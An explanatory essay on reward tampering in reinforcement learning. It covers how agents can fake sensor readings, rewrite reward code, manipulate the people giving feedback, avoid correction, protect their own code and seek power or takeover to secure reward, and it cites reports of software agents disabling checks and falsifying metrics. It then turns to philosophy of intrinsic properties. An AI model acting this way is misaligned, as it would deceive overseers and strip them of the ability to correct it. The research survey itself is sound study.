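# Reward tampering and what makes a reward signal genuine

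## How a reward signal is produced and where it can be tampered with

Reward tampering occurs when a learning agent improperly influences the process that produces its own reward. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a number after each step, called its reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase those numbers. Designers intend the number to measure how well a task is going. An agent can raise it without making progress on the task by fooling a sensor, rewriting the scoring program, or manipulating the person who assigns the reward. An older, looser term for this is wireheading, which comes from experiments on electrical stimulation of the brain.

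For a long time, most examples of reward tampering were hypothetical. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues wrote in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the learning agents of the day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That is now out of date. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several reports of software agents that disable the checks in a program, leak the answers or falsify intermediate metrics. The small trained agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used a tamper action when they had one and rarely finished their task.

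A tampered process can produce exactly the same reward that honest work would have earned. Whether the two rewards then deserve equal weight can mean more than one thing, and separating the meanings requires some knowledge of how an agent learns from reward and of the process that turns events in the world into a reward.

### How an agent learns from reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard picture, in which an agent interacts with an environment. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, such as the position of the pieces on a board. The agent picks an action using a rule called its policy, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. The usual formalism, the Markov decision process (MDP), adds the assumption that the next state depends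 only on the present state and action. The user defines the reward function to encourage the behaviour he or she wants.

Because rewards often come late, many algorithms learn a value estimate $V(s)$ for each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $g$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Murphy illustrates the discount with a corridor of five squares. Stepping onto the square at one end gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and no other move gives a reward. With $g = 0$ the agent considers only the reward from its next move, so only the square beside the goal has any value. With $g = 1$ an agent in the middle has no reason to prefer either direction, since it can turn round and reach the goal later for the same reward. With $g = 0.9$ the squares one, two and three steps from the goal are worth 1, 0.9 and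 0.81, so the agent prefers the shortest route.

An agent does not start out with these figures. It reaches them by correcting its own guesses. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ it computes the prediction error

$$d = r + gV(s') - V(s).$$

The terms $r + gV(s')$ are what the agent found, a reward plus the discounted value of the new state, and $V(s)$ is what it had expected. The agent then adds a small fraction of $d$ to the old estimate, so $V(s)$ becomes $V(s) + \eta d$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Computer scientists call $d$ the temporal-difference (TD) error. According to *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020), it is the most common formulation of what brain researchers call the reward prediction error.

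Suppose $g = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.1$, and the agent's current estimates are 0.5 for the square two steps from the goal and 0.8 for the square beside the goal. The agent moves from the farther square to the nearer one and gets no reward. The prediction error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.22$, so the estimate for the farther square rises from 0.5 to 0.522. The next step reaches the goal and ends the episode. Now $r = 1$ and there is no future reward to add, so $d = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ and the estimate for the nearer square rises to 0.82. Over many walks, the reward at the end of the corridor raises the estimates for the squares before it. Some algorithms use the same kind of correction to learn estimates for each action in each state, which the agent uses to choose where to go. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly without these estimates, but they also depend on $r$.

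In these equations $r$ is simply given. Outside the textbook, something has to compute it and deliver it.

### From the world to the number

Everitt and colleagues call the system that produces the reward signal the reward process. It typically includes sensors that measure the state of the world and a program that turns their readings into a number, which goes to the learning algorithm. People can often update the program.

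In their notation, $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ is the settings of the reward program at that time. The observed reward, which the agent receives, is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. The intended reward, $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, scores the same state with the settings that match the task the designers had in mind. If the program can observe the state only through sensors, it scores an observation $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the features that matter for the task relate to the sensor readings. An action can raise the observed reward by changing $S_t$, as the designers hoped, but also by changing $\Theta^O_t$ or $\Theta_t$.

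A commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online post about these distinctions, uses a cleaning robot to illustrate tampering at three points on the path that produces the reward. The robot loses reward whenever its camera detects a piece of trash, so at the sensor it can tamper by destroying the camera. This is reward-input tampering. A self-driving car does the same thing if it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Sensors are supposed to move, and a robot that turns its head changes the relation between the room and the picture without tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change to this relation as tampering only when the agent pushes it beyond its intended range of variation. They also tie the definition to the features that matter for the task. If a photograph is propped in front of the camera,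 the picture still accurately shows what is in front of the lens, so the relation between the whole state of the world and the picture is intact, but the relation between the trash and the picture is broken.

The robot can rewrite the program that computes its reward so that it always returns the maximum. This is called reward function tampering. The robot needs some way to change the program, and an unintended bug can provide one. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score.

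The robot can also leave the scoring program alone and interfere with the feed that carries the score to the learning algorithm. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word wireheading for this case, whereas Everitt and colleagues treat the program and its output together. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) goes further and holds that rewriting a function is no different from corrupting its output at every step, provided that the agent observes identical feedback. That seems right for a fixed period, but it leaves open how long the change lasts, as the paper's own platform, a simulated 3D world, shows. The reward there is the distance between two blocks on the floor, an offset block and a base block, with no separate reward channel, and the agent can push either block. Pushing the offset block spoils only the current reading, because the next write puts the block back,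 whereas pushing the base block shifts every reading from then on.

Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so designers often train the program that computes the reward on human ratings, comparisons or demonstrations. An agent that influences the people giving this feedback, or alters the data on its way to the program, engages in feedback tampering. This is a kind of reward function tampering because it ultimately changes the program. In a hypothetical case from Everitt and colleagues, a device that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update that keeps the reward at the maximum. Kumar and colleagues use a subtler running example, in which a personal assistant learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so the ratings go up.

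An assistant must influence its user to be useful, so it is hard to say which influence is improper. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward in this example as the user's satisfaction according to the idealized preferences they had before any manipulation. The definition is clear, but nobody can measure a person's idealized preferences. In their model, the agent can put a query $K$, whose true answer is $D$, to the feedback provider. The agent receives $c(S, K, D)$, where the corruption function $c$ depends on the state $S$ of the world at that time. Because the agent's actions affect the world, they also affect the feedback it receives. Whether an influence corrupts the reward also depends on the kind of feedback. Feeding a supervisor false news can make the supervisor's approval unreliable as a signal, while a reward based on the supervisor's bank balance stays as accurate as before.

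How easily an agent can tamper with its reward depends on the setting. In most simulations the reward channel lies outside the simulated world, and in robotics the machines that compute the reward are often well away from the robot, so the agent's actions cannot reach them. Learning only from data that others collected beforehand also removes most opportunities for tampering, but Kumar and colleagues expect real deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which restores those opportunities. The risk is greatest when the agent has to interact with the feedback mechanism to do its task. An assistant that talks with its supervisor all day can hardly avoid influencing them, whereas a robot that stacks boxes has little opportunity to do so. The risk can also grow when each action accomplishes more. If a single action is a whole instruction to a competent lower-level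 controller, complicated tampering may be only one step away from ordinary work, and the agent may stumble on it while exploring.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test their ideas on a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds and no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks there.

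In the version for reward function tampering, two special tiles hold the settings of the reward program. One setting is the reward per diamond and the other is the reward per rock, and the program pays

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Whenever the agent stands on a special tile, the setting there flips between $-1$ and $+1$. The program initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds, which is the wrong way round. A user stands on another tile and corrects both settings if the agent passes over it. The designers assume that the agent will not avoid the user's tile or step on the special tiles. The formula gives the observed reward per step in each case.

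| In the goal area | Initial program (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | After the user's correction (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | After the agent flips the diamond setting (both +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The column for the user's correction also shows the intended reward. An agent that maximises observed reward does best by setting both parameters to $+1$ and then collecting everything it can push. With one diamond and one rock in place, it receives a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

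By this definition, an agent also tampers if it leaves the special tiles alone but avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, because it prevents a correction from arriving. Tampering does not always produce a wrong reward. In the row for a single diamond, the corrected program and the tampered program both give a reward of 1, and the diamond is really there.

In the input-tampering version, the program works correctly, but the agent can alter the camera. The agent and the program both see only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent, and the program counts the diamonds it sees in the goal area. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare these fakes to pictures taped to the lens, because they move with the agent. Adding a fifth picture makes them all fall off.

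This grid has one real diamond. To do the task as intended, the agent takes one step up and one to the right, which pushes the diamond into the goal area, and then stops, receiving a reward of 1 per step. Tampering takes longer but yields more reward. The agent visits the diamond tile until fakes fill all four parts of its view, then goes and stands where it faces the goal area. The program can then count up to four diamonds there on every step, while the real one stays where it was. Tampering also has a drawback here, because a picture on the lens blocks the agent's own view, which it may need to find its way. If the reward program had its own camera, this drawback would disappear and the incentive to tamper would be stronger. In both grids, an agent that simply adds up observed reward can collect more by tampering than by doing the task.

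### Tampering and gaming

Agents can also collect unintended reward without interfering with the reward process. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, distinguishes reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Murphy describes a simulated footballer whose designers add a small reward for contact with the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, step back and touch it again instead of trying to win. The designers rewarded the wrong thing, even though the sensors work, the program runs as written and no one has misled anybody.

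Kumar and colleagues distinguish gaming from tampering using two assumptions that standard reinforcement learning makes about feedback. Feedback is accurate if what the designers supply represents what they want, and secure if the agent receives what the designers supply. Gaming becomes possible when feedback is inaccurate, and tampering when it is insecure. They imagine an agent that manages an economy and is rewarded based on unemployment, inflation, GDP and other indicators. Any such list leaves out things that people care about, and an agent that sacrifices those things to improve the listed figures is gaming. An agent that changes how the surveys work, so that reported unemployment falls but actual unemployment doesn't, is tampering. Using more and better-chosen indicators would help against gaming but wouldn't stop the agent from changing the surveys.

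The line between gaming and tampering is less sharp than this suggests. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their subject, yet they call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", in which a doctored reading leads the reward program to give the wrong reward. This makes sense because an agent that tapes a diamond to its lens leaves the program untouched, and a better program that also used the agent's past locations might have withheld the reward. Input tampering still differs from the footballer's trick because it changes how the readings relate to the world, while the footballer only sought out situations that the program rewarded too highly.

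Reward function tampering is also hard to define precisely. Under the grid's rules of movement, the special tiles are no different from the others. Everitt and colleagues concede that nothing in a standard MDP marks out part of the environment as a reward program, and that someone has to supply this interpretation along with the conditions under which the program is supposed to operate. Kumar and colleagues likewise admit that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to maintain the feedback mechanism. They instead measure the size of the corruption, as the difference between the value that goes into a register and the value that comes out. One of their examples shows why intention would be hard to build into the definition. An assistant enlarges the text on a user's screen, which is mostly an ordinary service, but if the new size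 makes part of the feedback survey easier to overlook, the assistant has also altered its own reward.

Whether a reward has been tampered with depends on what its designers meant the parts of the process to do, so it can't be determined from the reward's value alone.

### The same number for a diamond and a picture

Two agents, Delia and Tim, act in the grid with the vulnerable camera. Delia pushes the real diamond into the goal area. Tim tapes a picture of one diamond to the lens and faces the empty goal area. In both cases the camera shows one diamond in the goal area, so the program gives each agent a reward of 1. If both had expected 0.8 and the episode ends here, then $d = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ for both, and with a learning rate of 0.1 both estimates rise to 0.82. The updates are identical, even though the intended reward is 1 for Delia and 0 for Tim.

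Are the two signals equally valuable? People who disagree about this may be answering different questions.

Whether an agent's own objective ranks the signals equally depends on the agent. If it plans only by adding up observed rewards, it values every reward of 1 equally. But as *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes, the reward function is not necessarily the final goal of the policy that training produces. Designers can also build agents that judge plans by something other than future readings. Delia and Tim may therefore have different objectives even if they received the same reward.

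The designer must also decide whether training should give the signals equal weight. Kumar and colleagues point out that reward has two uses, which the textbook doesn't distinguish: evaluating how well a policy performs the task and giving the policy feedback to learn from. As an evaluation, Tim's 1 is clearly wrong, since he has delivered nothing. As feedback, it strengthens whatever led up to it, including a trip to the tile with the pictures. A designer who knew this would want to discard or correct the signal, but the designer may have only the camera and the number to go on.

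The remaining question is whether the signals are equally good for whoever receives them. This assumes that a reward can be good for its recipient, which hardly anyone would claim of a program in a grid this small. But the question is familiar for people. Everitt and colleagues list virtual reality among their real examples of input tampering, because people build the headsets partly to fool their own senses about where they are. Whether an hour on a simulated mountain is as good for someone as an hour on a real one is a question about that person's life. The simulated hour could be just as good for them even if no teacher should reward it. It could also be worse, even if they can't tell the two apart and have no preference.

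## Why an agent that maximises the signal is indifferent to its source

An agent that plans only by adding up observed rewards has no reason to prefer Delia's real diamond to Tim's picture of one. If tampering adds even a little reward, the agent ranks tampering higher. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) examined the consequences of this and whether agents with other goals do better.

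### The delusion box

The agents in the paper are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can generate, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful in theory because it always finds the best strategy, so its behaviour follows from its goal and not from planning mistakes.

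Ring and Orseau place a hypothetical device, the delusion box, between this agent and the world. At each step the world produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The function $d_t$ is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can make it output anything. The box stands for any way an agent might find to control its own inputs, such as putting a picture on the lens or breaking the wire that carries the reward. The agent doesn't know at the start that it has a box, so it has to find out by exploring.

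For a reinforcement-learning agent, reward is part of the observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it gives probability $P$ to the existence of the box and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step if the box exists and it leaves it alone. By relying on the box it can expect at least $P$ per step, counting nothing for the possibility that there is no box. By ignoring the box it can expect at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. Using the box is better once

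$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.6$ the threshold is about 0.71. Both estimates favour honest work, so the agent may switch earlier, but no later. As long as honest work yields less than the maximum reward, the threshold is below 1, so enough evidence for the box will make the agent switch.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not fix this. The goal-seeking agent in the paper gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, halved for each step of delay. But it judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations, so it can use the box to produce the shortest series of observations that would count as success. If three faked observations are enough and actually reaching the goal takes ten actions, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128.

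The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It also uses the box, because it can program the box to produce a sequence that is trivial to predict. It learns about the box early because each wrong prediction rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining probability. An environment with a starting probability of 1 in 1,024 therefore takes about ten errors to identify. If all environments with a box together have a probability of 1 in 8, the agent needs only about three errors to conclude that it is in one of them, after which observing the real world would only lead to more errors.

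Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. It gets utility by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and it can't use a sequence it has written itself to work out which of the many environments with a box it is in. To learn more, it has to let real observations through. Ring and Orseau claim only that the ideal version of this agent, which plans with full knowledge of its environment, will not use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly, and they suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. That seems a large sacrifice to keep an agent from deceiving itself, because a knowledge-seeking agent in the grid would study the diamonds and the rocks, and would push them into the goal area only if it learned something by doing so.

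Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments for the first three agents are written formally but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau acknowledge this and mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. They assume, among other things, that the agent has explored enough to become confident that the box exists. Hibbard grants that exploration can bring this confidence arbitrarily close to certainty. He also accepts their diagnosis, and his own remedy is to define utility over a learned model of the world.

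### When tampering pays

The delusion box costs nothing to use, whereas real tampering usually takes some work. Suppose honest work pays 0.6 a step, and building a box takes five unpaid steps, after which the box pays 1 a step. Over 20 steps, honest work yields $20 \times 0.6 = 12$ and the box yields $15 \times 1 = 15$. Over 10 steps, honest work wins by 6 to 5. With a horizon of $H$ steps, the box is better when

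$$H - 5 > 0.6H,$$

which means when $H$ is greater than 12.5. Better pay for honest work postpones the switch without preventing it. At 0.9 a step, the agent needs a horizon of more than 50 steps before the box is worth building.

Discounting has a similar effect. An agent with no fixed horizon and a discount factor of 0.9 values honest work at $0.6/(1 - 0.9) = 6$ and the box at $0.9^5/(1 - 0.9)$, or about 5.9, so it narrowly prefers honest work. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are 12 and about 15.5, so it builds the box.

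The agent may also doubt that the box will work. Let $p$ be the chance that it does. If a failed box leaves the agent with nothing for the whole 20 steps, building is worthwhile only when $15p > 12$, so $p$ must exceed 0.8. If the agent would notice the failure at once and could return to honest work for the remaining 15 steps, it would still collect 9, and $p$ would need to exceed only 0.5.

None of these sums depends on whether a reward came from the task. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 does the task because tampering would earn it slightly less discounted reward. A designer watching it would see nothing wrong, and might be surprised when it started tampering because a shortcut took four steps instead of five.

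An agent with a working box has something to protect. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can rewrite. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that makes the box output zero. The original agent then receives 1 at every step while its code survives and 0 afterwards, so maximising reward requires exactly the same behaviour as staying intact. The reinforcement-learning agent is well equipped to protect its code because it needs to overwrite only the reward and can use its other observations to watch for danger. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up their real observations to use the box.

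In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe the same danger in terms of power. They argue that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain as much power as it can, so that it can intervene in how its own reward is provided.

### The message and what it refers to

If designers tell an agent to maximise a number, it may seem unfair to blame the agent for doing so. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the designers would not solve the problem by instead intending the number as a message about something else, such as diamonds, and leaving the agent to work out what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward,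 and no observation can refute that.

Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Unlike the delusion box, the magic box is always accurate, so the designers have no trouble specifying what they want.

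The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box. On the "proximal" model, it equals the number in front of the camera. Both fit every reward so far, because nothing has come between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, so the proximal model is right. From then on, the agent can get the most reward by controlling what the camera records, whether or not that improves the world.

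The interviewers ask whether the designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the mark has to reach the agent somehow, perhaps through a button. A slightly longer proximal model, in which reward equals the number in front of the camera unless someone has pressed the button, then fits all the evidence. Enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model so unwieldy that the agent never considers it, and Cohen would like people to study this.

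The test with the sheet of paper refutes a claim about which numbers the agent will receive, but it doesn't show that the designers cared about the camera. An agent that distinguished the reward it received from what the reward was evidence for could conclude that the sheet had spoiled the reading. Cohen's conclusion holds only for an agent that aims at whatever determines its reward. Standard reinforcement learners are at least meant to do this, so the argument is worth taking seriously.

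### What the argument assumes

Cohen and his co-authors rest their case on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person does. | It may repeat what worked before and never consider the proximal model. |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth. | It may consider both models but never test them. |
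| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model. | It treats the intended source of reward as settled and gets on with the task. |
| 4. Testing the models is cheap. | It leaves the question open, because the answer isn't worth the cost. |
| 5. With a rich enough choice of actions, some way of securing control over its reward probably exists. | It has a reason to take control but no means of doing so. |
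| 6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. | People may be able to stop it. |

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to adopt the proximal model. Assumptions 5 and 6 are about whether it can act on that model against human resistance, so if either fails, the agent is less dangerous but just as indifferent to the source of its reward.

In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen gives examples of agents to which the argument does not apply. A chess program probably violates assumption 3. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result, and the program could hardly test the complicated one by making chess moves. An agent that works in the real world has to know about computers and cameras anyway, so for it the proximal model adds little complexity.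 A short-sighted agent that cares only about its next five rewards violates assumption 4, since an experiment would use up much of the time it cares about. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates assumption 2, although he doubts that ordinary progress in the field would produce one by accident.

Fin, one of the interviewers, wonders why an agent would take over the world when it could just change a line of its own code. Cohen answers that a maximal reward today is worth little to a long-term planner if someone switches it off tomorrow. The agent would also have to secure the computer, and it would never quite finish. If more resources could reduce the risk of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would use them.

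This conclusion goes much further than the example of a robot with a picture on its lens, and it depends heavily on assumptions 5 and 6. The indifference itself requires much weaker assumptions. An agent that considers both models, tests them and aims at whatever determines its reward will treat the box as a detail of the apparatus.

### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the usual training methods will probably not produce agents whose main goal is reward, because reward changes a network without specifying its goals. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Tim would be one if he preferred the picture with reward to the real diamond without it.

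His example is a robot that puts trash in a can while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens the processing in the network that led to the action. That processing is mostly about trash, because the robot has been handling trash, so training builds a tendency to recognise trash and put it away. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates, and it can consider pressing the button itself. It evaluates this plan by its current values, which concern trash. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the can, so it decides not to press it.

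Textbook theory includes proofs that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, which appear to contradict this. Turner replies that these proofs don't apply to real agents. In the corridor of five squares, the value of the goal spreads back to every other square. Under the same conditions, the value of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would spread back until the agent set off to find it. But the value spreads this way only if the agent tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

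Another argument that training will produce reward optimizers is that it selects the agents that get the most reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, and it produced animals that want food and company.

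Turner limits his claim in several ways. He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, because it is designed to maximise reward, but he doubts that training will produce anything like AIXI. He expects trained agents to care about reward to some extent, as people care about pleasure. If an agent happens to press the button early in training, the update will make it press again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effect. Training on many unrelated tasks might also lead agents to care about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. In a note added in 2023, he restricts the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan.

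In the interview, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to use the score to find out what counts as success and then pursue that, which he regards as the same as pursuing reward. More generally, he finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. He thinks the dispute over the chess program is partly verbal. One person may say it wants to win at chess and another that it believes reward comes from winning at chess, but both descriptions fit the same behaviour and depend on the same strong bias against the proximal model.

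The video game example shows that a capable agent must sometimes use reward as information, but not that it wants the score for its own sake. A person who learns an unfamiliar game by watching the score may have no interest in changing it by editing the file that stores it. Cohen can fairly answer that nothing in the agent's training taught it to reject an edited score, at least if it never had a chance to edit the file. But nothing taught it to want one either, so training leaves both possibilities open.

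### The button and the wire

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example that falls between these positions. An agent gets a reward of 1 whenever someone or something presses a button on the wall. The agent can see the button and will probably come to want it pressed, so it will take control of the button if it can. Shorting the wire that runs from the button through the wall would produce the same reward, but the agent won't necessarily want to do that, even if it fully understands how buttons and wires work.

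Byrnes's explanation uses the value estimates from the corridor. The agent learns to value whatever has tended to come just before reward, which so far has been a pressed button. When it considers breaking open the wall, it judges the plan by its current estimates, which give a high value to a working button and none to a shorted wire. If it did short the wire, perhaps by accident, the reward would raise its estimate for that action, and each repetition would raise it further. Byrnes compares this to an addictive drug. Someone who has never taken the drug can understand exactly what it does and still not want it.

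A commenter who discussed the example with Byrnes thought this was too delicate to rely on. The commenter argued that a very simple agent would be content with a video of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and a still cleverer one would see that the button mattered only because of the wire. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in the video, because no reward follows it. His answer doesn't cover the wire, because reward does follow in that case.

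They also disagreed about why most people don't want to take cocaine. Byrnes sees people as reinforcement learners who have come to value things in the world. The commenter attributed their reluctance to evolution, which did much of the learning in advance and gave people an attachment to reality. If so, an agent that learned everything from its own rewards might have no such protection. Byrnes replied that evolution often works through reward, for example by making heights frightening and leaving people to learn how to avoid cliffs. Human behaviour can't settle the disagreement, because people have both inborn drives and a lifetime of learning.

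If the designer put the button there for a person to press when satisfied, an agent that takes it over has already tampered with its reward. The agent does care about the source of its reward, since it prefers a pressed button to a shorted wire that gives the same reward, but it has come to value the wrong part of the reward process. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, suggests that an agent that cares only about trash might still seize the button to prevent anyone from changing its values.

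### Which agents are indifferent

An agent that ranks plans only by the rewards it expects to receive is indifferent to the source of those rewards. This is true of AIXI and of a simpler program that learns a model of its surroundings and searches it for the plan with the highest predicted reward. The goal-seeking agent with a delusion box shows that the same problem arises for agents that pursue goals rather than rewards. Any agent that scores its success entirely from its observations will accept faked observations that score as well as real ones.

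An agent that starts out uncertain about what its reward refers to becomes indifferent to the reward's source if it meets Cohen's assumptions 1 to 4 and aims at whatever turns out to determine the reward. Training a network with reward doesn't guarantee that it will become indifferent, and the algorithm probably matters. One participant in the debate over Turner's essay proposed a grid in which the agent does an easy task near its starting point, while a pattern of buttons far away determines the reward. An automatic system sets the buttons to match the agent's performance 99% of the time and at random otherwise. The participant expected an agent trained only by gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps, to learn the task and never touch the buttons, provided that random meddling reduced its reward. Agents that plan with a learned model would discover the buttons more often,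 and an agent built to explore thoroughly would be the most likely to use them to gain reward in the remaining 1% of cases. These are predictions, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained models do seek reward.

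## Whether intrinsic and extrinsic properties separate genuine from tampered reward

Delia's reward for a real diamond and Tim's for a picture of one were the same number, yet the designers would call hers genuine and his tampered. Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it because of how the thing is in itself, and extrinsic if the thing has it partly because of its surroundings or history. Being genuine and being tampered are both extrinsic properties, so a genuine reward isn't genuine because of some inner quality that a tampered one lacks.

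### Lewis's distinction

The usual introduction to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties is David Lewis's *Extrinsic properties* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1983). Lewis lists shape, charge and internal structure as intrinsic. Being a brother, being in debt, being within three miles of Carfax (a crossroads in Oxford) and thinking of Vienna are all at least partly extrinsic. Some properties are more extrinsic than others. Being a sibling is more extrinsic than being a brother, because being a brother also requires being male, but both depend on having a relative.

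Lewis describes the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties in several ways. A statement that ascribes an intrinsic property to a thing is entirely about that thing. The thing has the property in virtue of how it is, not how anything else is. Any perfect duplicate of the thing also has the property, but duplicates in different surroundings have different extrinsic properties. A coin and a perfect copy of it have the same shape and mass, even if one is in a pocket and the other is at the bottom of the sea.

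Lewis notes that these descriptions are circular. Two things are perfect duplicates if and only if they have the same intrinsic properties, so we can't use duplication to explain intrinsic properties to someone who understands neither concept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) says that many writers mistakenly use "relational" as the opposite of "intrinsic". Having longer legs than arms involves a relation, but the relation is between parts of the same person, and the property seems to be intrinsic to that person. A property is extrinsic if it depends on something outside the thing that has it, so whether a property counts as extrinsic depends on where the thing ends.

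### A definition in three steps

To avoid circularity, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim in effect defined an intrinsic property as one that a thing could have if it were alone in the universe. In *Defining 'intrinsic'*, Lewis and Langton (1999; first published 1998) call an object lonely if no contingent object wholly distinct from it exists, and accompanied otherwise. A contingent object is one that might not have existed, so an object can be lonely even if numbers exist. Kim's definition wrongly counts loneliness as intrinsic, since an object alone in the universe is lonely, but its loneliness depends on the absence of other contingent objects.

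Lewis and Langton add further conditions, including that an intrinsic property be independent of company. This means a lonely thing can have the property or lack it, and so can an accompanied thing. Being a cube meets this condition. Loneliness fails because no accompanied thing has it, and being six metres from a rhododendron fails because no lonely thing has it.

Some contrived extrinsic properties pass too. One is the property of being either cubical and lonely or non-cubical and accompanied. A lonely cube has it, a lonely sphere lacks it, a sphere with company has it, and a cube with company lacks it. Lewis and Langton exclude such properties by relying on the idea that some properties are more natural than others. Charge marks a real similarity between the things that have it, while the contrived property only groups unlike cases together. They call a property disjunctive if it has the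 form "A or B", where A and B are natural properties but the combination is not, or is much less natural than they are.

As Weatherson (2001), in *Intrinsic Properties and Combinatorial Principles*, sets it out, the definition then has three steps.

1. A property is basic intrinsic if it is independent of company and is neither disjunctive nor the negation of a disjunctive property.
2. Two things are duplicates if they have exactly the same basic intrinsic properties.
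3. A property is intrinsic if no two possible duplicates differ in whether they have it.

The last step lets harmless compound properties count as intrinsic. For example, being a cube or a sphere is disjunctive and therefore not basic, but it counts as intrinsic because duplicates always have the same shape and so never differ in this property.

Dan Marshall and Josh Parsons raised a problem for the definition using the property of being such that there is a cube. A thing has this property if it is a cube or if there is a cube anywhere else in its universe. The property passes all four tests, since a lonely cube and a sphere beside a cube have it, while a lonely sphere and each of two spheres in an otherwise empty universe lack it. Yet it is plainly extrinsic, so the definition works only if the property is disjunctive.

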